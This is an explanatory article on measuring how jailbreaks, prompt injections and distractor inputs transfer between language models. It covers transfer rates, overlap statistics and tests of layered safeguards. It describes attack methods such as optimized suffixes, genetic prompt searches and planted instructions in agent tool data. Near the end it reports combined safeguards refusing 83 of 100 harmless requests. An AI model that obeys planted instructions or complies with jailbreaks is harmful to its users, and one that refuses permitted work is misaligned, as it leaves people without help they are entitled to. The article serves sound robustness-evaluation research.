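# Transferability of adversarial examples among language models: how it is measured and why low transfer does not show robustness

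## What it means for an adversarial input to transfer

An adversarial input is one that someone builds or chooses to make a machine-learning model fail. For a large language model, failure can mean giving a wrong answer, complying with a harmful request, or following an instruction that an outsider has planted. An input that makes one model fail sometimes makes others fail too, including models with different designs from other companies. Researchers call this transfer, and they measure it by running the same inputs on several models and counting the failures the models share.

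Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, where they added irrelevant text to maths problems. One problem asks for the probability of at least ten heads in twelve flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips came up heads. The answer is 7/128, since 56 of the 1,024 sequences for the other ten flips contain at least eight heads. DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, answered the original problem correctly. When a sentence about how much cats sleep was added to the end, it answered 7/32. The added sentence doesn't change the problem, and a person would ignore it.

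Most research on language models concerns failures with worse consequences. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that a user gives a model to make it comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from two kinds of prompt injection by who is working against whom. In a direct prompt injection, a user works against the restrictions of an app developer. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in data that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys it. All of these failures can be counted in the same way as the cat sentence, because each model either fails on a given input or does not.

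### Source, target and judge

Rajeev and colleagues found the cat sentence through an automated search. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each maths problem by adding words before or after it, DeepSeek's V3 answered the rewritten problem, and another model compared the answer with the correct solution. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The researchers began with 2,000 problems, dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong in their original form, and found rewrites that made V3 answer incorrectly for 574 of the remaining 1,618. They then gave those 574 rewritten problems to the same company's more capable R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 got about 114 of them wrong.

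Here V3 is the source model, on which the researchers found the inputs, and R1 is the target model, on which they then tried them. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make a given model fail, so for V3 it is 574 out of 1,618, or 35%. The transfer rate is the share of inputs breaking the source model that also break the target, here 114 out of 574, or about 20%. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this the fooling rate and the source model a surrogate. They write the rate as Q/P, where P is the number of inputs that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target.

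A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether a response counts as a failure. Judging can be unreliable even for arithmetic, which should be the easy case. When Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the inputs that had succeeded on R1, only about 60% of the rewritten problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That would leave roughly 55 of the 114 as valid successes. Harmful requests have no answer key, so the judge must decide how much help counts as compliance.

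The 35% for V3 and the 20% for R1 do not show that R1 is harder to break, because the two rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. V3 counted as broken on a problem if any of up to 20 versions worked, and GPT-4o wrote each new version after the last one had failed on V3. R1 saw only one version of each problem, and nobody had adjusted it to R1. The two models also faced different sets of inputs, since the 574 given to R1 had already worked on another model.

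The cat sentence itself turns out to be a poor traveller. Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that can follow any problem and tried them on another 225 problems. Counting a problem as broken if any of the three worked, R1's error rate went from 1.5% to 4.5%. But if the paper numbers the three in the order in which it introduces them, the cat sentence alone left R1's error rate where it was, and most of the effect came from the other two. (The authors write in their abstract that the sentence more than doubles a model's chance of error, which is hard to square with that result.)

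### Robust against whom, and at what cost

Robustness is a worst-case property, defined as resistance to the best attack available within a stated set of permitted attacks and a stated budget. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question as whether any adversarial example exists within a specified neighbourhood of a natural input. For the coin problem, the neighbourhood could be every version with one irrelevant sentence added at the end. If any of those sentences produces a wrong answer, the model is not robust on that problem, no matter how many of the others leave its answer unchanged.

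Performance on a fixed list of attacks is a different quantity. Write $s(a,m)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ on model $m$, $A$ for the set of permitted attacks, and $L$ for the list that a tester actually tried, all of it drawn from $A$. Then

$$\max_{a \in L} s(a,m) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a,m).$$

Robustness concerns the right-hand side, but testing a model on a list measures only the left. A high number on the left shows that the model is vulnerable, but if the number is low, the right-hand side could still be anything from that number up to 100%. A list of finished texts cannot include an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the model or defence under test using its responses or internals. The gap has been large in practice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks that one group designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences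 for classifiers and got past all of them.

The definition works only if the permitted set has limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that anyone who proposes a defence should state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may change the meaning of a maths problem can always get an answer that doesn't match the original solution. This had happened in the 40% of cases that Rajeev and colleagues threw out by hand.

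The statement should include the attacker's budget for the same reason. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on queries, computing resources and time, all of which directly affect a test's outcome. The amount of text an attacker may add also affects it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), all six models got worse at maths word problems as the experimenters inserted more irrelevant material. At one level of difficulty, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of reasoning steps right with one irrelevant item and 19% with fifteen, so a test with only one item would have made the model look more robust.

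The attacker's access to the model makes the largest difference for transfer. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output, which guides the search. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for instance by knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Other attackers have no contact with the target until the attack itself and reuse something that worked elsewhere, such as a jailbreak copied from a forum. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes this case in its scale of attacker knowledge as "no-box", meaning no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

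A plain transfer test measures how the target holds up against this last kind of attacker. The boundary with black-box attacks is not perfectly sharp. NIST describes attackers who train a substitute model on the target's replies, run a white-box attack on the substitute and try the result on the target, so their search does use some information about the target. Still, an attacker who has the parameters can also send queries, and one who can send queries can also try borrowed inputs, so the best borrowed attack can never beat the best attack that uses the target's parameters. This ordering applies to the best possible attacks, so a careless white-box test can still find less than a diligent search through queries. A transfer test therefore samples only from the part of the permitted set that the least informed attackers can find.

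### Two meanings of "weak"

In papers on transfer, the words "weak" and "strong" can refer to a model's capability, meaning how well it does ordinary tasks, or to its resistance, meaning how seldom attacks break it. Rajeev and colleagues call V3 "weaker" than R1 because it is worse at reasoning, while other authors call a model weak if it breaks easily. A claim like "attacks transfer between weak models" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which property is meant.

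There is decent evidence that the first property does not bring the second with it. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Each model answered every version five times, and a judge model marked the answers against a verified solution. A second judge model re-marked 2,750 responses and agreed on 97.6% of them. The passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason step by step by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. This is a single-author preprint about one subject, and since every model got the same passages, it measures average damage from a fixed set of inputs, not the worst case. Still, if extra reasoning filtered out irrelevant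 text, some sign of it should have appeared across more than 45,000 responses.

Resistance is hard to compare between models, even when it isn't confused with capability. Rajeev and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. With any of their three additions, its error rate reached 8.0%, against 4.5% for R1, and they took this as a sign that the smaller model was more vulnerable. But the smaller model also made more mistakes without the additions. Its error rate rose 2.83-fold and R1's rose threefold, so on that measure R1 was very slightly less resistant.

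### From image classifiers to chat models

The idea is older than language models. NIST traces known attacks of this type back to 1988, and to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters. The modern field dates from 2013, when two groups independently showed how to use a model's gradients (the white-box calculation described above) to find inputs that it would misclassify. One of them, Szegedy and colleagues, did this to deep neural networks for images, with pixel changes too small for people to see, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Gu and colleagues credit papers from 2014 and 2016 with observing that such an image often deceives a second network as well, even one with a different architecture. An attacker could therefore work without any access to the target. Another group then found single noise patterns that, when added to most images, cause networks of several architectures to misclassify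 them.

Text was harder to attack than images. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, point out that words are discrete, unlike pixel values, so the image methods tend to produce sequences that are not words. Readers also notice a changed word more readily than a changed pixel, and changing one word can alter a sentence's meaning. Attacks on text classifiers became common only after a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, and many worked by replacing words with synonyms.

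In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of transfer among text classifiers. They trained 63 models, from small networks to the BERT family, to sort news stories by topic or film reviews by sentiment. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 texts by swapping words for synonyms, then tested a random 500 of the successful attacks on the other models. The transfer rate on news stories averaged about 35%. A few stories with only one or two words replaced fooled all 63 models.

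Yuan and colleagues found that transfer rates depend on direction. Inputs built against LSTMs, a common older type of network, fooled BERT-type models 19% of the time, while inputs built against BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. A transfer rate therefore describes an ordered pair of models, and swapping source and target can nearly double it. The researchers also found that some targets break more easily whatever the source, so a raw transfer rate reflects the target's fragility as well as what the two models share. To correct for this, they trained each target twice from different random starting points, measured how often attacks transferred between the two copies, and subtracted that rate before comparing sources.

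In 2023, Zou and colleagues claimed that suffixes they had optimized on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would also jailbreak commercial chat models when added to a harmful request. NIST concludes that an attacker can use an open-weight model to prepare attacks on a closed system they can only query. Later work found that such attacks transfer inconsistently.

A low transfer rate does not by itself show that a model is robust, though it may reassure the developer. Suppose a company collects a thousand jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models, tries them on its own new model, and finds that only twenty succeed. The new model may be hard to break, but the jailbreaks may instead be specific to the models on which people found them, in which case an attacker who spent an afternoon on the new model would find ones that work.

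## Counting the failures two models share

A transfer rate is one of several statistics that researchers calculate from the same table of failures. The table has a row for each input and a column for each model, with a 1 where the model failed and a 0 where it didn't. For a pair of models, most of these statistics need only four counts: the number of inputs $N$, the two models' failures $a$ and $b$, and the shared-failure count $s$, which is the number of inputs on which both fail. The choice of inputs and the judge's accuracy affect the counts but not the formulas.

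### Bounds, rates and correlations

The shared count can't exceed the number of times either model fails. It also has a floor. The number of inputs that break at least one of the two models is $a+b-s$, because adding $a$ and $b$ counts the shared failures twice, and this number can't be larger than $N$. So

$$\max(0,\; a+b-N) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

The upper limit matters more in practice. A model that fails on 10 inputs out of 1,000 shares at most 10 failures with any partner, even if all ten also break every other model in the table. The extreme case is a column of zeros. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, sorted prompts into 625 types and searched for types that drew harmful responses. They found 370 for Meta's Llama-3-8B, 146 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and none for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini therefore shares zero failures with the other two, and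 this would be true whatever weaknesses the three had in common. (Even the zero depends on scoring, since GPT-5-Mini's worst responses scored exactly 0.50 and the paper counts only scores above 0.5.)

The two transfer rates divide the shared count by the failures of whichever model is the source:

$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{s}{a}, \qquad T_{B\to A} = \frac{s}{b}.$$

When both rates come from one table, their ratio is $b/a$, so the asymmetry adds no information beyond the two failure counts. This doesn't apply to Yuan and colleagues' text classifiers, where each direction used a separate set of inputs built against its source model.

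Jaccard similarity treats the two models alike. It divides the shared failures by the inputs that break either model:

$$J = \frac{s}{a+b-s}.$$

If the two models fail equally often, a Jaccard similarity of $J$ corresponds to a transfer rate of $2J/(1+J)$ in both directions. A similarity as low as 0.25 therefore corresponds to a 40% transfer rate.

None of these numbers allows for coincidence. If A fails on a share $a/N$ of all inputs, and its failures have nothing to do with B's, then it should also fail on about that share of the $b$ inputs that break B. The chance overlap is therefore

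$$E = \frac{ab}{N}.$$

The phi coefficient compares the shared count with this expectation. It is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros:

$$\phi = \frac{Ns - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}.$$

Phi is 0 when the overlap equals chance, 1 when the columns are identical and −1 when each model fails exactly where the other doesn't. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same relation the other way round. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two failure rates, the rate at which both fail is

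$$p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

so it splits into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation.

Phi is defined only when each model fails on some inputs and succeeds on others. In a plain transfer test, every input has already broken the source model, so the source's column is all ones and the formula divides zero by zero. This is the case for the 574 maths problems that Rajeev and colleagues passed from V3 to R1. With no record of inputs on which V3 succeeded, the test can only measure R1's failure rate on that set.

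### Four invented models

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 inputs on four models, A, B, C and D. A fails on 600 inputs, B fails on 500, and both fail on 380. C fails on 20, D fails on 10, and both fail on 6. A also fails on 18 of the 20 inputs that C fails on.

| | A and B | C and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of each | 600, 500 | 20, 10 | 600, 20 |
| Shared failures | 380 | 6 | 18 |
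| Lowest and highest possible count | 100, 500 | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Chance overlap | 300 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Transfer, first to second | 63% | 30% | 3% |
| Transfer, second to first | 76% | 60% | 90% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Highest possible phi | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

A and B share 380 failures and C and D share only six, but phi is higher for C and D because it accounts for how many failures each pair would share by chance. If A and B failed independently, they would still share about 300 failures, so most of the 380 can be expected from how often the two models fail. C and D would share, on average, one failure in every five tests of this size, and they share six in one test.

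Jaccard similarity agrees with the raw count here because it doesn't correct for chance. Independent models with the failure rates of A and B would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.38, compared with 0.007 at the rates of C and D. For two models with the same failure rate $p$, the chance value is roughly $p/(2-p)$, so two independent models that each fail on 90% of inputs score 0.82. A Jaccard value is hard to interpret without this baseline. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a chance baseline, although it compares sets of components inside a model rather than sets of failures. Its similarities were 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance.

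Transfer rates can be badly misleading when one model fails much more often than the other, as with A and C. 90% of C's failures transfer to A, but A fails on 60% of all inputs, so 60% of C's failures should transfer even if the two models' failures were unrelated. In the other direction, only 3% of A's failures transfer to C. That is close to the highest rate possible, 3.3%, because C failed only 20 times.

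Phi doesn't rescue this pair. Its value of 0.09 looks like no relationship, yet the most it could have been is 0.12. If $b$ is the smaller of the two failure counts, the maximum is

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{b\,(N-a)}{a\,(N-b)}},$$

which reaches 1 only when the models fail equally often. The cap affects published results. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a single model, searching afresh against each one for ways to elicit 100 harmful behaviours. One safeguard, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, let 72% of attempts succeed. Another, a separate model that screens requests and responses, let through 3%. The phi between the two was 0.110, against 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the screening model. At those failure rates, though, phi can't go above about 0.11. The few behaviours that got past the screening model were nearly all ones that also got past the filter.

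One fix is to divide the excess over chance by the largest excess possible, $(s-E)/(\min(a,b)-E)$. This gives 0.40 for A and B, 0.59 for C and D, and 0.75 for A and C, so A and C, the pair with the lowest phi, now rank highest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar scaling for cases where two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

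Another repair is to use the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each model has a hidden margin of safety on every input, that the margins follow a bell curve, and that a model fails when its margin drops below some threshold. It then estimates how closely the two models' margins move together. The estimate is about 0.50 for A and B and 0.83 for C and D. The choice of measure also matters with real data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models on a set of maths problems. The average phi between their errors was 0.53, while the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78.

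I don't think any one of these should be the main number reported. If a paper gives $N$, $a$, $b$ and $s$ for each pair of models, readers can calculate all of them.

### Small counts, easy inputs and hard inputs

The six failures that C and D share are almost certainly not a coincidence, since two independent models with the same failure rates would share six or more less than once in ten million tests. But six cases are too few to measure the strength of the relationship precisely. C fails in six of the ten cases where D fails, and an exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 26% to 88%. With the two failure counts held fixed, this corresponds to a phi between 0.17 and 0.62, which includes the 0.33 for A and B. If a judge reversed its verdict on one model's response in a single shared case, phi would fall by 0.05 or 0.06 for C and D, but would change by only about 0.002 for A and B.

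Resistant models produce few failures, so overlap statistics are least reliable for the models whose developers would most like to cite them. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into this problem when they repeated their experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than their first model. With no safeguard in place, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours. They ran the same attack three times with different random seeds, and comparing each pair of runs gave phi values of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. They report that the 0.50, which came from the first two runs, would have supported a clear conclusion that no longer held after the third run.

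Phi also depends on inputs that break neither model. Suppose the tester adds 9,000 harmless questions to the invented test, and all four models handle every one. A still fails 600 times and B 500 times, with 380 failures in common, so their transfer rates and Jaccard similarity don't change. But the overlap expected by chance drops from 300 to 30, and phi rises from 0.33 to 0.68. Two papers can report very different phi values for the same pair of models because one included more easy inputs.

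A more serious problem is that the formula for chance overlap, $ab/N$, treats all inputs as equally likely to break a given model, which is never true of a real test set. Imagine 1,000 inputs, half of which break any model 90% of the time and half of which break any model 10% of the time. Two models whose failures are independent on each input will each fail about 500 times and share about 410 failures. The formula gives a chance overlap of only 250, and phi is 0.64, although the models have nothing in common beyond facing the same mixture of inputs.

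Differences in how easily behaviours can be elicited seem to account for much of the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed found among their safeguards. Phi averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs that excluded the screening model, but fell to 0.171 when they controlled for how easily each behaviour could be elicited from the undefended model. Repeated runs of the attack on the undefended model agreed with each other at 0.62 on average, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Comparing a phi of 0.6 with zero instead of with that level would make it look like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

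Pairwise numbers also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models could each fail on 500 of 1,000 inputs, with every pair sharing exactly 250 failures. There could be 250 inputs that break all three models, plus a separate 250 for each model that break it alone. Or each pair could share a different 250 inputs, with the last 250 breaking none of them, so that no input breaks all three. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases. Chen proves the general result for three or more models and finds that the gap is large in practice. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the tetrachoric correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 cases, the exact interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

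### Overlap tables for real models

Several recent papers report an overlap figure for every pair of models, though many of them concern ordinary mistakes. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives the Jaccard similarity of each pair's classification errors. *Feedback Friction* (2025) counts the mistakes that each pair of three Llama models shares on several benchmarks, then divides the number of questions all three got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The result was 35.7% on a set of competition maths problems, 6.9% on graduate-level science questions and 0.7% on five-digit multiplication. The low figures may mean that the models fail on different questions, as the paper infers, but the ratio is also low whenever one of the three seldom fails, for the same reason that C's overlap with A was low.

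*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 0.423 on one collection of results, compared with 0.127 for random choices. This is good evidence that the models' errors have something in common, but it doesn't show how often both models fail on the same question. Two models that were both wrong on only one question in a thousand would score 1 if they gave the same wrong answer to it. The measure also has no clear counterpart for jailbreaks, which have no short list of wrong answers to choose from.

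For attacks, the closest thing to a full table comes from Munshi and colleagues. They tested five further models with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries each and published the Jaccard similarity of every pair:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 3.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | | | |
| Haiku 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

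The three Anthropic models, from the Haiku and Sonnet lines, overlap with each other no more than they do with the models from Meta and Mistral. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 have the highest overlap, although they come from different companies, and the search filled the most cells for these two models.

These values measure overlap in prompt types, not in the prompts themselves. The 625 types form a 25-by-25 grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt phrases its request and the other for how much authority it claims. The researchers searched each model separately, so two models "share" a cell even if different prompts filled it. A language model placed each prompt on the grid, and biases in its scoring may have created some of the overlap. The twelve cells that the paper lists as most universal use only five of the 25 positions on each axis, as would happen if the scoring model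 tended to give round numbers.

It is also unclear what the matrix counts. A second table in the paper groups 193 cells by how many models they were common to, from one to all five. The paper reports that 296 cells worked on no model, which leaves 136 of the 625 unaccounted for. The 193 cells imply an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.42, lower than every value in the matrix. Perhaps the matrix includes all the cells that a search filled, not only those with a harmful response. The matrix's range of 0.48 to 0.69 is best taken as a rough measure of whether the same styles of prompt work on different models, and it can't be converted into a transfer rate for individual jailbreaks.

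In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) ran the same inputs on three kinds of model that help decide what a search engine shows: a retriever that finds passages, a reranker that reorders them, and GPT-4o acting as a judge of relevance. The attacks inserted search terms into unrelated passages or unrelated sentences into relevant ones. An attack succeeded if the altered passage ranked first or, for GPT-4o, received a perfect score. A diagram of the successful attacks has entries in every region, so some attacks fooled only one model, some fooled two, and some fooled all three.

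The overlap depended strongly on the type of attack. When the passages contained planted search terms, the retriever and the reranker shared many failures, but GPT-4o shared few because it almost never failed on them. With inserted sentences, GPT-4o failed often and shared many failures with both. The bounds that the failure rates place on the overlap explain a good part of this, so a large shared region in a diagram of failures may only reflect that one model is very fragile. In one setting, which added a sentence to the start of passages of about 50 words, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 93.0% of the altered passages and the retriever ranked 31.8% of them first. At least 24.8% must therefore have succeeded against both models, and the figure would be 29.6% if the failures were independent. With 200-word passages, GPT-4o failed every time, so every attack that succeeded against the retriever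 also succeeded against GPT-4o.

The lowest overlaps come from an older study of machine translation. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, added or replaced one adjective in English sentences so that a system would mistranslate an ambiguous word into German. In one case, adding "large" before "boot", meaning the boot of a car, made the system translate it as footwear. They trained three types of network on the same data and compared the sets of successful attacks. The Jaccard similarity was 10.1% to 18.2% for film subtitles and 5.7% to 9.1% for news. Two copies of one network, trained with only the random starting point changed, had a similarity of 25.2% on subtitles and 12.4% on news.

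If the two copies failed about equally often, those values correspond to transfer rates of roughly 40% and 22%. They are low for models that differ only in a random seed, but probably well above chance, because the attacks seldom worked. If each copy had failed on one sentence in twenty, independent failures would give a similarity of under 3%.

Six years later, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked the same question about chat models. They used 150 models with a billion parameters each, from 25 sets of pretraining data, three pretraining runs per set and two safety training runs per pretrained model. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, so the table held failure rates instead of ones and zeros, and they correlated its columns as for phi. With only 20 answers per prompt, even identical models would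 show somewhat different failure rates, so they measured how well each model agreed with itself and corrected for that noise.

Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models from runs on different data, so most of the drop came from repeating the pretraining. Some of the remaining agreement reflects the mix of strong and weak prompts described above. For a subset of prompts that combined 91 jailbreak templates with 300 harmful requests, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The difference in correlation between same-run pairs and separate-run pairs trained on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

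Chang and colleagues also calculated something closer to a transfer rate. They called a jailbreak reliable if it worked on a model at least 90% of the time. Jailbreaks that were reliable on one model were also reliable on a second 75.0% of the time for models from the same pretraining run, 60.9% for separate runs on the same data and 58.7% for models trained on different data. The first figure is surprisingly low for models with a correlation of 0.984. This is probably because the cutoff is strict, and a prompt that works about 90% of the time on both models can fall just above it on one and just below it on the other. Since even near-copies reach only 75.0% by this measure, the 60.9% for separate runs is better compared with that figure than with 100%.

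## Which inputs are counted and how a failure is scored

The same two systems can have a transfer rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of safeguards compared Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model, with the same model behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. When the researchers added one ready-made suffix to each of 100 harmful requests, about a third of the attempts jailbroke the unfiltered model, and none got through the filter. When they used prompts that a search had built from ordinary sentences, 76 out of 100 jailbroke the unfiltered model, and the filter stopped none of them.

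### Four ways to choose the inputs

The simplest design runs a fixed public set of inputs on every model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) did this with 20 open-weight models and 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. An input doesn't have to break any particular model to be included, so readers can calculate phi as well as transfer rates.

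However, the figures describe only that set. The 10,329 inputs come from only 33 strategies, so a model whose training happens to defeat one strategy resists 313 inputs at once. Public prompts also end up in training data. Chang and colleagues removed benchmark prompts that also appeared in their models' safety training, but an outside tester can't do this for a commercial model whose training data is secret. A model trained on the set may resist it but still fail on reworded versions, which would make its measured overlap with other models too low.

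The second design optimizes inputs on one source model, as Rajeev and colleagues did with V3. It estimates how well an attacker would do if they could search for attacks on the source but not on the target. The result depends on the search method as well as the models, since a search that stops at its first success keeps inputs that barely work on the source. It also depends on which harmful requests the source can be made to answer. Suppose half of harmful requests are easy to get answered and half are hard, and attacks found on the source succeed against the target for 60% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. If the attacks that work on the source are split evenly between easy and hard requests, 35% of them will transfer. If they are all for easy requests, 60% will transfer, even though the target is the same.

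A third option is to pool attacks that have already succeeded somewhere. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using attacks from a public competition. The 464 contestants planted instructions in material that 13 models read while carrying out tasks with software tools. The researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. This estimates how often a target fails against a mixture of attacks that have each worked at least once. The rates are far higher than in the competition, where failed attempts also count. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 8.5% in the competition and 45% with the pooled attacks.

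The mix of attacks in the pool depends on which models the contestants broke. The limit of nine restricts how many attacks easily broken models contribute, but still only 44 of the 2,679 came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate transfer. Each target is also tested on the attacks that first succeeded against it. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the pool, or about 67 attacks. At least half of its own 44 worked again when the researchers reran them, so at least 22 of the 67 weren't transfers, and its failure rate on attacks from other models was at most about 1.7%.

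The last design attacks each model separately for the same harmful goals and compares the lists of goals reached. No prompt has to work on both models, so this measures whether the same goals are reachable, not whether prompts transfer. Readers can also easily mistake a better search for a more fragile system. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack succeeded on 15% of requests against the model alone and on 50% when a safeguard ran several randomly altered copies of each prompt and returned one of the majority's responses. Judging by these rates, the safeguard appears to have made the model much easier to break.

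Running the same prompts on both systems removed most of the difference. Prompts from the search on the bare model succeeded 15% of the time without the safeguard and 17% with it. Prompts from the search on the safeguarded model succeeded 42% of the time without the safeguard and 53% with it. The second search had mostly found better prompts, partly because it continued from the first search's results.

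### Three questions about layered safeguards

Developers often put several safeguards around one model, hoping that each will stop what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this approach on a stack of seven safeguards: two text filters; two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations; a guard model that screens requests and responses; an instruction that primes the model to refuse; and the majority vote over altered prompts. Against each safeguard, they ran three genetic searches from independent starting points. A genetic search repeatedly recombines the most promising prompts.

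Same-goal overlap measures whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goals against each of two safeguards, writing a new prompt for each safeguard. Same-prompt overlap measures whether a single prompt gets past both. The whole-stack rate is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system.

Same-goal overlap, same-prompt overlap and the whole-stack rate can't substitute for one another. Suppose one safeguard blocks garbled text and another blocks fluent text. An attacker might achieve every goal against each safeguard separately without ever finding a prompt that passes both, so same-goal overlap would be complete and same-prompt overlap would be zero. The whole-stack rate doesn't follow from the two overlaps, because the attacker needs a single prompt that passes every safeguard, and some safeguards change what later ones receive.

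Repeated runs of the attack on the model without safeguards served as the control for overlap due to shared goals. Agreement between these runs, measured by phi, averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a phi above that average, but by at most 0.026. This is within the range for repeated runs, so these five pairs could not be distinguished from two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

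Differences in difficulty between goals could by themselves produce most of this agreement. The observed phi averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs without the guard model. A statistical model in which goals differ in difficulty but the safeguards otherwise fail independently of each other predicted an average of 0.487 for the same pairs.

Same-prompt overlap gave very different results for the same safeguards. The researchers took 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and ran all 800 on every safeguard and the bare model. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes stopped none of them. Their phi was 1.000, compared with 0.582 for same-goal overlap, only because both behaved exactly like the bare model. The researchers recommend always scoring the bare model on the same prompts to expose such cases.

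It also identifies safeguards that block many prompts but prevent few successful attacks. On Llama-2, the other probe stopped 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the successes and failures with the probe correlated at 0.965 with those of the model alone.

The whole-stack results can be compared with a prediction from the separate attacks, which counts a goal as reachable only if the attack on every safeguard in the stack reached it:

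| Safeguards in the stack | Goals reached, whole stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Most effective safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| One text filter and the majority vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

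Attackers got through more often than predicted in every configuration except the full stack, where the guard model leaves almost nothing to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the safeguards interacting when combined, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Each run on the bare model reaches about 74% of the goals, and two runs agree at 0.62, so only about 67% of goals appear in both. This gap of 7 percentage points occurs without any safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. A prediction that requires six separate searches to succeed should underestimate the success rate by even more.

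The evidence that the safeguards interact is better on harmless requests, where no search is involved. The seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them when tested one at a time, and 83 when combined.

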